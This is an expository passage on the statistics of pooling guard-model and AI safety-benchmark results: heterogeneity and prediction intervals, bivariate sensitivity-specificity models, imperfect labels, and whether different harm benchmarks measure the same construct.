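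Having only seven datasets is a bigger problem. If the differences are normally distributed, seven of them are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere between about 7 and 25 points. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* notes that in medicine, three surveys of Cochrane reviews found medians of seven, six and three studies per meta-analysis, which is too few for Q to be very informative.

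Mátrai and colleagues tested prediction intervals on simulated data. With seven studies and an I² of about 71%, most methods' 95% intervals covered only 80–90% of the true effects on average. One method, which uses repeated simulation, averaged about 94% coverage, but many of its intervals covered nearly all the true effects and a few covered far less than 95%. The guard-model intervals should have better average coverage because sampling error is a small part of the spread, but any single interval based on seven datasets can still be much too wide or too narrow.

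The formula also assumes a normal distribution, but F1 can't exceed 100. Applied to WildGuard's own scores instead of differences, it gives a prediction interval of 55 to 116. Taking differences makes the problem less visible but doesn't remove it. On SimpleSafetyTests, both models score close to 100, so they have almost no room to differ. PolyGuard's perfect score on that dataset also gives an estimated standard error of zero, and so an infinite inverse-variance weight. Another problem is that F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number, while medical researchers have models that treat the two error rates as a pair.

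HarmBench contributes 57% of the total squared deviation from the mean, and removing it narrows the prediction interval by about a third. It could arguably be left out because it is one of the two all-harmful sets. But Deeks and colleagues warn that almost any study has some feature that could justify excluding it, and they recommend showing the analysis both with and without the outlier.

### Are the datasets a random sample?

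The random-effects reading is not straightforward here because nobody drew the seven datasets at random from a list of all harm datasets. Most meta-analyses don't sample their studies at random either. Berk has argued that the inferential statistics of meta-analysis make no scientific sense without random sampling from a defined population, and that researchers should write conventional literature reviews instead. *Unjustified inferences about meta-analysis* is a reply to him.

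The random-effects model needs only a weaker assumption, that the datasets are exchangeable. This means that before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect a higher value on one dataset than on another. Raw F1 scores clearly fail this condition, because anyone who knows the base rates can predict higher scores on the all-harmful sets. Differences between models come closer to meeting it, but we could have guessed beforehand that NemoGuard and WildGuard would each have an advantage on their own developers' datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest.

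The simple formulas also assume that the results are independent. Aegis and Aegis 2.0 are two versions of one project, so their results may not be independent. If they always gave identical results, the standard error of the mean would be about 13% larger than the formula's estimate. But NemoGuard scores 8.0 points below WildGuard on Aegis and 6.1 points above it on Aegis 2.0, so the two versions aren't duplicates for this pair of models.

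The Qwen team's average for responses has a similar overlap. Its seven datasets include BeaverTails and Think, which consists of reasoning and answers that the team generated from BeaverTails prompts and had people label. NemoGuard trails WildGuard by 5.9 points on BeaverTails but leads by 6.5 on Think, so shared prompts evidently don't guarantee similar results when the responses and labels are new.

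Dependence that affects all the datasets would be harder to detect. For example, all seven prompt sets are in English, and researchers compiled them for testing models. If these shared features favour one model, they shift every difference in the same direction, and we can't detect that shift from the spread of the differences. The prediction interval could then be reasonable for an eighth research dataset of the same kind but wrong for a company's traffic.

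### Explaining the differences

Meta-regression tries to explain heterogeneity instead of just measuring it. It fits a line through the studies' results using some characteristic of each study, xₖ:

yₖ = a + b · xₖ + remaining heterogeneity + sampling error

The slope b estimates how much the result changes when the characteristic increases by one unit. More precise studies usually get more weight. For guard models, yₖ could be the difference between two models, and xₖ could be the base rate, the share of jailbreak prompts or the strictness of the label guideline.

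Deeks and colleagues generally advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, and cite the usual advice to have at least ten for each characteristic. The running example shows why. If we regress NemoGuard's difference from WildGuard on the base rate (the share of harmful examples), again leaving out Aegis 2.0, NemoGuard loses 2.2 points relative to WildGuard for every 10-point rise. The base rate seems to explain almost half the variation. But the 95% interval for the slope runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.1, and leaving out HarmBench as well halves the slope.

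Adding more characteristics would improve the fit without improving the explanation, since a regression with six of them fits any seven results perfectly. Some of the characteristics are also correlated. ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation have the most permissive labels and the lowest base rates of the six datasets, so a regression can't separate the effects of the two characteristics. Even with hundreds of datasets, a pattern across datasets might not hold for individual prompts. For example, a model might do worse on datasets whose prompts are longer on average but do equally well on long and short prompts within each dataset.

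### A meta-analysis of classifiers

In *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025) pooled results for sentiment classifiers, which sort Twitter posts into categories such as positive and negative. Twenty studies from 2022 met their criteria and reported 195 accuracies in total, between 2 and 39 per study.

Several accuracies from one study are unlikely to be independent, so Rohde and colleagues used a three-level model. For result i in study j,

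yᵢⱼ = μ + ξⱼ + ζᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall mean, ξⱼ is the amount by which study j differs from it, ζᵢⱼ is the further difference of result i from the rest of its study, and εᵢⱼ is sampling error. The same model could put Aegis and Aegis 2.0 in one group. Because some accuracies were close to 100%, the researchers first transformed them to a scale on which the sampling variance depends only on the number of posts.

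The mean accuracy was 80%, with a confidence interval of 75% to 85%. Q was 518,042, but it would be about 194 if all the true values were equal. About 71% of the variation was between studies and 29% was within them, so almost none came from sampling error. Q is large partly because of the large numbers of posts, so it doesn't show how widely the accuracies vary.

Rohde and colleagues don't report a prediction interval, but their variances imply one of roughly 47% to 99%. A new classifier could therefore be nearly perfect or, with two equally common categories, no better than guessing, though someone who read only the confidence interval might expect an accuracy of about 80%. An earlier meta-analysis of 1,169 results found a similar mean, about 78%, so the mean is fairly reproducible even though it's a poor prediction for any one classifier.

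The team then tried to explain the variation. Their preferred meta-regression used the type of algorithm, the language of the posts and the number of categories, and explained 34% of the variance between studies and 23% of the variance within them. A version with all twelve recorded characteristics had 29 coefficients for 20 studies. The 95% interval for one coefficient, the effect of an unspecified topic, ran from −16.4 to +15.8 on a scale that goes only from 0 to about 1.6.

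They criticized the measure they had pooled, accuracy, because it depends on how common each category is and how many categories there are, so results from different studies aren't directly comparable. They used it because most studies reported it, and 77% of the results came without the table of counts needed to compute a better measure.

### Apples and oranges

The objection that an average mixes incomparable things is as old as meta-analysis. In 1977 Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass combined hundreds of evaluations of psychotherapy, which covered different therapies, patients and measures of success, and concluded that therapy works. Eysenck ridiculed the project in *An Exercise in Mega-Silliness* (1978). Other critics said that Smith and Glass were comparing apples and oranges, and that results are comparable only if the studies are the same.

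Glass replied that apples and oranges are both fruit, so it makes sense to mix them when the question is about fruit. He also thought comparing identical studies would be pointless, since their results could differ only by chance. Deeks and colleagues take much the same view. Their example is averaging trials of different drugs from one class to learn how well the class works. They add that reviewers must be clear about the underlying question that all the studies address.

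Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues in its series "Meaningless Means" that many meta-analytic averages include invalid tests and combine incommensurable results. One post is about an average effect of 8.7% for "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented.

For guard models, a broader question might be how well a model matches, on average, the harm policies that companies use. A macro average could answer it if the datasets were a fair selection of those policies. The Qwen team used seven datasets that researchers happened to publish. These may still be a reasonable selection, but nobody has compared them with the policies of companies that use guard models.

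Harm datasets also differ from the drug example because each has its own definition of a correct answer, whereas trials of a class of drugs can all count the same outcome, such as deaths. Deeks and colleagues distinguish variation in the patients and treatments from variation in how studies define and measure outcomes, and harm datasets vary in both ways. The second kind of variation suggests that the studies are not all estimating the same quantity, even if the treatment works equally well in all of them.

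Deeks and colleagues add that quoting an average may be misleading when results vary considerably, particularly if they point in different directions. NemoGuard beats WildGuard on three of the seven datasets and loses on four.

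## Would pooling misses and false alarms separately repair the average?

F1 combines misses and false alarms within each dataset, so an average of F1 scores can't show which error a guard model tends to make. Medical researchers who pool studies of a diagnostic test keep the two errors separate by recording the share of sick patients the test detects (sensitivity, or recall) and the share of healthy patients it clears (specificity, or one minus the false-positive rate). In their chapter of Cochrane's handbook on test accuracy, *Interpreting results and drawing conclusions*, Bossuyt, Davenport and colleagues (2013) prefer such pairs to a single number because the two errors usually have different consequences. A false alarm in cervical cancer screening causes anxiety and further examinations, while a miss can delay treatment by years.

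They also advise reviewers not to average precision directly, since the result would apply to some average but unknown base rate. Reviewers should first pool sensitivity and specificity, then calculate precision at a realistic base rate. Average F1 has the same problem as average precision, because it doesn't correspond to any particular base rate.

### Modelling the two rates together

The usual method is the bivariate model of Reitsma and colleagues. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, describe it in two levels. Within study i, the hits and correct passes follow binomial distributions that depend on the study's true sensitivity Sᵢ and specificity Cᵢ. Between studies, the log odds of the two rates follow a joint normal distribution:

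(logit Sᵢ, logit Cᵢ) ~ Normal(means μ_S and μ_C, variances σ_S² and σ_C², correlation ρ)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). Log odds have no upper or lower limit, so the model can't produce an impossible interval like the one that reached an F1 of 116 for WildGuard.

Takwoingi, Dendukuri and colleagues (2023), in *Code for undertaking meta-analysis*, fit the model to 37 studies of anti-CCP, an antibody test for rheumatoid arthritis. The means convert to a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 96%. The variances imply that true sensitivity lies between about 31% and 89% in 95% of studies. The correlation is −0.48, so studies with higher sensitivity tended to have lower specificity.

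Rutter and Gatsonis describe the same data with a threshold θᵢ and an accuracy αᵢ for each study. In the simplest version,

logit(recall) = θᵢ + αᵢ/2 and logit(false-positive rate) = θᵢ − αᵢ/2

A higher θ means the test gives more positive results to sick and healthy people alike, and a higher α means it separates them better. The full model also has a parameter that lets α's effect vary along the curve. According to *MetaBayesDTA*, which presents software for these analyses, the two models are equivalent in practice unless researchers add study characteristics to them.

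### The threshold effect

Lowering a test's cut-off raises its sensitivity and its false-positive rate together. Studies that use different cut-offs therefore lie along a curve, even if the test separates sick from healthy people equally well in all of them. Suppose three teams test one guard model at different cut-offs:

| | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| High cut-off | 50% | 1% |
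| Medium cut-off | 91% | 9% |
| Low cut-off | 99% | 50% |
| Separate averages | 80% | 20% |

The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds that the model flags a harmful text divided by the odds that it flags a safe one. It is about 99 at all three cut-offs but 16 at the averaged point, which isn't on the curve. At a false-positive rate of 20%, this model would have a recall of 96%, but the separate averages imply about five times as many misses.

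Averaging the log odds instead gives the medium cut-off, because the three points form a straight line on that scale. Real studies fit a line less closely, and they contain different numbers of sick and healthy people, so analysing each rate separately can give the same study different weights. The joint model also uses the correlation between the two rates to estimate how much of the variation runs along a curve.

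A pooled point can still be hard to use when the studies behind it used different cut-offs. Takwoingi, Riley and Deeks (2015), in *Meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies in mental health*, discuss 30 studies of a questionnaire for bipolar disorder that used several cut-offs. They call a summary point from mixed cut-offs "clinically uninterpretable", since no clinician could choose a cut-off from it. They therefore pool only the 19 studies that used the recommended cut-off of 7, which gives a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 79%, and draw a curve for all 30. Results varied considerably even among the 19, so a common cut-off doesn't remove all the differences between studies.

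### When the labels move instead

A guard model may use the same cut-off on every dataset while each dataset sets its own threshold for what counts as harmful. The merged benchmark from Harsh and colleagues is a clear example. Its main source is RealToxicityPrompts, whose texts have toxicity scores from Perspective. They label one of these texts harmful if its highest score is above 0.5, and they also report results for other label cut-offs. The table shows the results for the Qwen guard model, with false-positive rates and odds ratios calculated from their counts.

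| Label cut-off | Labelled harmful | Recall | False-positive rate | Odds ratio | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 71% | 25% | 7.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 79% | 76% | 33% | 6.4 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 84% | 46% | 6.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 32% | 90% | 56% | 7.0 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 92% | 58% | 8.5 | 0.49 |

The model flags the same 53,000 or so texts in every row. As the labels become more permissive, the texts still labelled harmful are the most toxic ones, which the model usually catches. The borderline texts it flags change from hits to false alarms. The five points lie close to a single curve, as if someone had changed the model's cut-off. A joint analysis would correctly attribute most of the variation to a difference in strictness, whereas F1 falls by 33 points, largely because the base rate falls.

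This works because the labels move along one scale. Policies that cover different categories can change the odds ratio itself. Suppose a guard model has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% on datasets that share its policy, which gives an odds ratio of 171. Another dataset adds drug crime, which the guard model's policy doesn't cover. A quarter of the dataset's harmful examples are about drugs, and the guard model flags only 5% of those. Its recall falls to 69%, its false-positive rate stays at 5%, and its odds ratio drops to 42. The joint model would estimate lower accuracy on this dataset, although the guard model applies its own policy as well as before.

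### Imperfect reference standards

Medical researchers judge a new test against a reference standard, such as a laboratory culture or a psychiatrist's diagnosis. The standard bivariate model assumes that the reference is always right. If it isn't, even a perfect test appears to make mistakes.

Separating misses from false alarms doesn't fully solve the base-rate problem, because recall is independent of the base rate only when the labels are accurate. If 100 of 1,000 texts are truly harmful, and annotators overlook 10% of the harmful texts and wrongly mark 5% of the safe ones, they label 135 texts harmful, 90 of them correctly. A perfect guard model flags just the 100 harmful texts, so its measured recall is 90/135, or 67%. If 500 of the texts were harmful, the same annotator error rates would give it a measured recall of 95%.

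If researchers know the reference's error rates, they can correct for them algebraically. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for imperfect references, found seven such corrections. It also covers discrepancy analysis, which uses a further test to settle the cases where the new test and the reference disagree. Researchers usually advise against this method because it gives biased estimates. The CourtGuard audit of harm labels had much the same design, since human auditors examined only the cases where CourtGuard contradicted the label.

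Latent-class models dispense with a perfect reference. They treat the true state of each patient as unobserved and infer it from the pattern of results on several tests. With three guard models, the chance that the first two flag a text and the third passes it is

π · S₁ · S₂ · (1 − S₃) + (1 − π) · (1 − C₁) · (1 − C₂) · C₃

where π is the true share of harmful texts. The analyst looks for values of π and of the three models' sensitivities and specificities that best reproduce how often each pattern occurs.

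This formula assumes that the models' mistakes are independent given the text's true state. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that this assumption often fails when tests work in similar ways, and that ignoring the dependence can bias the estimates. Guard models are likely to make dependent mistakes because developers reuse one another's training data. Analysts can model the dependence, but Asselineau, Perez and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, caution that different ways of modeling it can give inconsistent results.

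A second assumption, that all the tests measure the same underlying disease, is harder to defend for harm datasets. Menten and Lesaffre call it critical in a meta-analysis, where studies may use different tests, because otherwise the unobserved variable may differ from study to study. Patients with suspected rheumatoid arthritis either have the disease or don't, even if nobody can tell for certain. But a question about controversial politics can be harmful under BeaverTails' taxonomy and fall outside OpenAI's without either group of annotators having made a mistake. A latent-class model would still return an estimate of the "true" share of harmful texts, but its harmful class would consist of the texts that the chosen guard models tend to flag together, and adding a few models with a broader policy could change it.

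### Two models with opposite errors

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology, tested general-purpose language models and guard models as content moderators. Its benchmark has about 200 texts from each of seven datasets, and roughly half of the texts are harmful. (One dataset, ToxiChat, is a set of dialogues and not the ToxicChat in the Qwen team's table.) Two of the general-purpose models make opposite errors. The last column of the table assumes that exactly half the texts are harmful.

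| | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Accuracy | F1, harmful class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 54% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 68% | 0.59 |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.67 |

OLMo is more accurate, but Llama has the higher F1, even though it would score at least as well by flagging everything. A user can't tell from either number that Llama would block most harmless messages and OLMo would let through most harmful ones.

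OLMo separates harmful from safe texts better than Llama does, with an odds ratio of about 8 compared with about 2, so the two models differ in more than their cut-offs. OLMo's low false-positive rate may partly reflect the test format, in which models answered "A" to flag a text and "B" to pass it. Hu swapped the letters for four models on three datasets, and the direction of error reversed in 4 of the 12 combinations, all with OLMo or Gemma-2-9B.

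To choose between moderators, Hu adds up the expected cost of errors:

cost = (1 − π) · false-positive rate + π · λ · miss rate

where π is the share of harmful texts and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. If half of all texts are harmful, Llama is cheaper than OLMo once a miss costs more than 1.6 times as much as a false alarm. If 5% are harmful, a miss has to cost about 31 times as much. Among the six general-purpose models, OLMo is the cheapest when 1% of texts are harmful, even if a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. But its cost is then 0.15 per text, while flagging nothing costs 0.10. In every case where Hu's comparison favours OLMo, having no moderator would be cheaper still, which a ranking of moderators can't reveal.

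Hu's results also include a real case like the drug-crime example. The guard model ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful texts, and it missed most of the harmful texts from BeaverTails, whose taxonomy is much broader than its own. Recording its misses separately from false alarms reveals the problem, but we can't tell from the miss rate alone whether the model detects harm poorly or applies a narrow policy.

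### What a ranking by recall rewards

Harsh and colleagues rank guard models by recall alone because they consider missing harmful content riskier than flagging safe content. A classifier that flagged every text would have scored 100%, compared with 83.97% for the top-ranked Qwen model.

Qwen ranks first because the researchers count its "controversial" verdict as harmful, which gives a false-positive rate of 46%. If they made the less strict choice and counted it as safe, recall would be 46.75%, the false-positive rate would be about 7%, and Qwen would rank tenth. The mean of recall and specificity would hardly change, from 69% to 70%.

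The first setting ranks lower on other measures in the same paper. It is second by F1, fifth by accuracy and seventh by the mean of recall and specificity, which the paper reports as the ROC area. NVIDIA's Nemotron is first on all three. The researchers point out that Qwen has the highest recall at every label cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7. That is some evidence of robustness, but we would also expect it of the model that flags the most texts.

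The value of this trade depends on the base rate. If 1% of 100,000 texts were harmful and the benchmark's error rates held, Qwen would catch about 67 more harmful texts than Nemotron and raise about 14,700 more false alarms, or roughly 220 for each additional catch. That might be acceptable in some products, such as one where a false alarm only sends a text to a slower automatic check, but almost certainly not in one that blocks every flagged message.

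However, these false-positive rates probably overstate the rates on ordinary traffic. About four-fifths of the benchmark's safe texts have a highest toxicity score between 0.3 and 0.5, just below the cutoff, so many of the "false alarms" may be texts that a reasonable annotator would call harmful. Perspective's scores are also an imperfect reference because the researchers average the scores of each prompt and its continuation, but say they tested the guard models only on prompts. If so, part of the label depends on text the models were not given.

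The odds ratio can also mislead. ShieldGemma ranks eleventh with a recall of 45%, but its odds ratio of 6.2 is almost the same as Qwen's 6.1, which suggests that the two differ only in strictness. When controversial texts are counted as safe, however, Qwen has a slightly higher recall than ShieldGemma and a lower false-positive rate (7% against 12%). Only the paired rates at both settings show that Qwen is the better model on this benchmark.

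### Base rates, trade-offs and definitions

If the labels are accurate, pooling the miss and false-alarm rates jointly removes the effect of the base rate, and users can then calculate precision or F1 for the base rate they expect. It also shows the trade-off between the two rates. Datasets that contain only harmful examples, such as HarmBench, would contribute to the estimate of recall but provide no data on false alarms.

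The Qwen team's published table isn't enough for such an analysis. It gives only F1, and many combinations of recall and false-positive rate produce the same F1 at a given base rate. Even the full counts would provide little data for estimating the bivariate model's five parameters, because only five of the seven datasets contain safe examples. The table does have an advantage over much medical evidence, because every guard model was tested on every dataset. Menten and Lesaffre cite a review in which only 31% of the available studies compared diagnostic tests directly.

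Pooling misses and false alarms separately does not remove differences in how datasets define harm. If datasets differ only in strictness, the joint model can treat the difference as a shift in threshold. If they cover different categories of harm, it counts the mismatch as lower accuracy. Reviewers of the bipolar questionnaire could restrict their average to the 19 studies that used the same cut-off. The equivalent for guard models would be several datasets labelled under one guideline. Aegis and Aegis 2.0 come closest to that in the Qwen team's table, but WildGuard and NemoGuard rank in opposite orders on the two.

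## Do different harm benchmarks measure the same thing?

Psychologists faced this question long before guard models existed. They can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they infer them from test scores, and two tests with "anxiety" in their titles may measure different things. An unobserved property like anxiety is called a construct, and a test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct its users think they reflect. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that psychologists must investigate construct validity whenever they have no fully adequate standard to check a test against.

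Within one dataset, a guard model is scored against that dataset's labels. But labels from different datasets conflict, so no single set can establish how good the model is at detecting harm in general. Treating an average over datasets as a measure of that skill assumes that all the datasets reflect it.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If its scores also correlate at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career plans, anxiety becomes the better explanation. So the evidence comes from the pattern of high and low correlations. A single correlation that is lower than expected is hard to interpret, because either test may be flawed or the construct may not exist.

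### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. Every test combines a trait, which is what the tester wants to measure, with a method, such as a questionnaire or ratings by classmates. Both affect the scores. To separate them, researchers measure several traits by several methods and compute all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

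- Measures of one trait by different methods should correlate substantially. This is convergent evidence.
- They should correlate more than measures that differ in both trait and method.
- They should also correlate more than measures of different traits by the same method.
- The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

The last three provide discriminant evidence, which shows that the tests can tell traits apart. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected how much classmates liked a child in general.

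Correlations with tests of other traits can also be too high. In the 1930s, three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and with parts of an ordinary mental test at 0.29 to 0.48. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the test had failed to establish social intelligence as a separate trait. They also thought that psychological tests typically fail the third requirement, so a harm benchmark that fails it has the same problem as many psychological tests.

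Few developers of language-model benchmarks look for this kind of evidence. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged almost half of those definitions contested, giving "harmlessness" as one example. Only 35% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half gave some evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers accepted such things as the use of realistic tasks as evidence.

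### Five prompt sets and five scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) is the closest match to Campbell and Fiske's design. The researchers tested chat models on five benchmarks of harmful requests: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, so we might expect them to agree. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is a judge model with its instructions and scale. The researchers combined every prompt set with every scorer, giving 25 versions of the test.

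The study tested 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, three "abliterated" models, whose refusal behaviour had been removed, and six models fine-tuned by third parties for uses such as finance and medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so any difference between scorers on a prompt set comes from the scoring.

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97.4% of answers to its own prompts unsafe. The StrongREJECT scorer rated about 45% of the same answers unsafe, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer checks whether the model gave some kind of answer, while JailbreakBench's checks whether the answer contains specific harmful details. A scorer that rates almost everything unsafe can't distinguish between models, so the researchers left ForbiddenQuestions' scorer out of comparisons that depend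 on such distinctions.

The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 across scorers with the prompts fixed, and 0.099 across prompt sets with the scorer fixed. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive". Unsafe rates also varied much less across prompt sets with some scorers than with others. The standard deviation was 0.056 with JailbreakBench's strict scorer and 0.142 with StrongREJECT's.

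A harsh scorer might still rank models in the same order as a lenient one. The scorers and prompt sets mostly agreed on which models were safest and least safe. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. But the ranks of the seven models that averaged between 5.9 and 10.5 varied much more, with one finance model spanning nine positions. A buyer would most need help choosing between these seven models.

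In the trait-and-method analysis, the harm categories are the traits and the benchmarks are the methods. The first column of figures gives the average rank correlation between different benchmarks on one category. The second gives the average correlation between that category and the others within a benchmark.

| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
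|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | **0.842** | 0.813 |
| Adult content | **0.849** | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | **0.803** | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | **0.812** | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | **0.804** |
| Malware | 0.782 | **0.809** |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | **0.659** |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | **0.719** |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | **0.759** |
| Privacy | 0.290 | **0.685** |

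Four of the ten categories meet Campbell and Fiske's third requirement. But the margins in the first seven rows are all below 0.03, and with 13 models a correlation of 0.8 is uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction. Whether fraud passes and malware fails is therefore largely a matter of chance. Knowing which of those seven categories a score comes from adds almost no information, since a model that does badly on fraud does about as badly on malware.

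The last three rows are different, with gaps of 0.33 to 0.40. Privacy scores seem to measure different things in different benchmarks. For example, when a model explains how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information, some scorers count any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others require usable steps. Noise is an unlikely explanation for the gaps, because noisy privacy scores could hardly correlate at 0.685 with other categories in the same benchmark.

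The researchers matched categories by name, which is risky. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of earlier classifiers, describes a comparison in which one dataset's "hate speech" was very different from a second dataset's and fairly close to a third's. Definitions can matter more than names. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), a classifier trained on one dataset's broadly defined "toxic" class was 96% accurate on another dataset's broadly defined "abusive" class but did worse on classes for specific kinds of harassment.

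### Fifty-six benchmarks

In a much larger but less tidy study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 chat models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They then dropped eight, four because the best models barely beat the median model and four because the scores depended on whether models followed a format.

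Benchmarks of the same capability usually ranked the models alike, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often did not, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. For refusal, bias and "safety detection", many correlations were close to zero or negative.

Two benchmarks can give similar totals for different reasons, so the researchers also looked at answers to individual questions on 37 benchmarks. They assumed that model m answers item i correctly with probability

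P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ)))

where θₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks they fitted this formula twice to 80% of the answers, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then predicted the remaining answers. If the two benchmarks measure one ability, the second version should predict no better than the first.

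Using separate abilities instead of a single one raised the ROC area of the predictions by an average of 0.012 for two benchmarks of the same capability and 0.032 for two benchmarks of the same safety concept. The largest gain, 0.062, came from pairing refusal of harmful requests with over-refusal, the refusal of harmless ones. Scores on those two concepts correlate at −0.42 because models that refuse more of the harmful requests also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones. All these gains are small in absolute terms, so a single ability still predicts most answers fairly well.

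Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks correlate because they score answers in similar ways. For pairs of refusal, reasoning and comprehension benchmarks, they related each pair's correlation to whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. When they sorted the benchmarks into three formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they only separated benchmarks judged by a language model from all others, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

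That result is weaker than it looks, because a regression can't separate format from concept well for refusal benchmarks. In this comparison, all but one of them (a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench) use a language model as judge, and no other benchmarks do. Bias tests provide better evidence because several of them measure two traits, racial and gender bias, with the same method. The correlation between race and gender scores from one test was on average 0.72 higher than the correlation between two tests' scores for the same kind of bias. Method therefore mattered more than trait, as it did in the schoolchildren's ratings.

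The researchers repeated their analyses separately on models released before and after October 2024. The gap between capability and safety was larger among the newer models (0.38) than among the older ones (0.21), so older and weaker models do not explain it.

### The three tests of harm detection

Most of those safety benchmarks test how a chat model behaves when someone asks it for help. Only the safety-detection group tests how well models classify text, which is a guard model's job. According to the appendix, its three benchmarks are Aegis, the judgement task from SG-Bench, and Civil Comments, a set of comments from online discussions. Civil Comments defines toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. That definition covers insults but arguably not a polite request for bomb-making instructions.

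The weak correlations in this group are the closest evidence we have on whether harm-classification datasets agree, and they fit the conflicting definitions described so far. But three benchmarks provide only three correlations, and the scores also differ for reasons unrelated to how harm is defined. Desai and colleagues scored Aegis by F1 and the other two by accuracy. About 89% of the Civil Comments examples are non-toxic, so a model that never flagged anything would be 89% accurate. Most prompts in the Aegis test set are harmful, so F1 favors models that flag a lot. A permissive model would therefore do well on Civil Comments and badly on Aegis even if both teams of annotators had followed the same guideline.

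The item-level test has a related problem because it gives each model a single ability, which can't describe differences in strictness, even within one dataset. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their formula assumes a single dimension and won't suit every benchmark.

### Reasons for a weak correlation

Even one benchmark's total may mix several tendencies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the answers of 81 chat models to 398 HarmBench prompts to find how many dimensions of ability are needed to predict held-out answers. The best one-dimensional formula had a log-loss, a measure of prediction error, of 0.322. With separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, it fell to 0.258, perhaps because reciting song lyrics and explaining how to make a weapon are different kinds of misbehaviour.

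*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), however, reports that a single dimension dominates models' answers to MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts. That dimension accounts for over seven times as much variation as the next. On XSafety, another multilingual set, the ratio is 3.3, which the paper treats as borderline.

A narrow range of models can also lower the correlation between benchmarks. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.90 over a wide range of models, they would correlate at only about 0.46 among models with a quarter of the spread in scores on one benchmark, although the benchmarks haven't changed. Stewart and colleagues found that the average model passed 92% to 94% of the items in three of four refusal datasets, including SimpleSafetyTests. Guard models also score close together on SimpleSafetyTests. Khan and Hadfield-Menell included three abliterated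 models, which widened the range and probably raised most of their correlations.

Noise also lowers correlations. If the reliability of a benchmark is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Two benchmarks that measure exactly the same thing would correlate at 0.5 if half of the variation in each were noise. Noise matters most for scores on single categories, which may be based on a few dozen prompts.

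### Reasons for a strong correlation

Some benchmarks agree. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks using 134 chat models. Ability estimates from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal, correlated at 0.89, so averaging those two would be reasonable. But a single factor explained only 47% of the variation across all eight benchmarks. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

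The groups are named for traits, but they also match scoring methods. All four benchmarks in the strictness group use language models as judges. Both benchmarks in the contextual-harm group search the answer for fixed strings, and the two in the truthfulness group do neither. Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, is in the truthfulness group with TruthfulQA. Its content may explain that placement, but trait and method match so closely that a method effect can't be ruled out.

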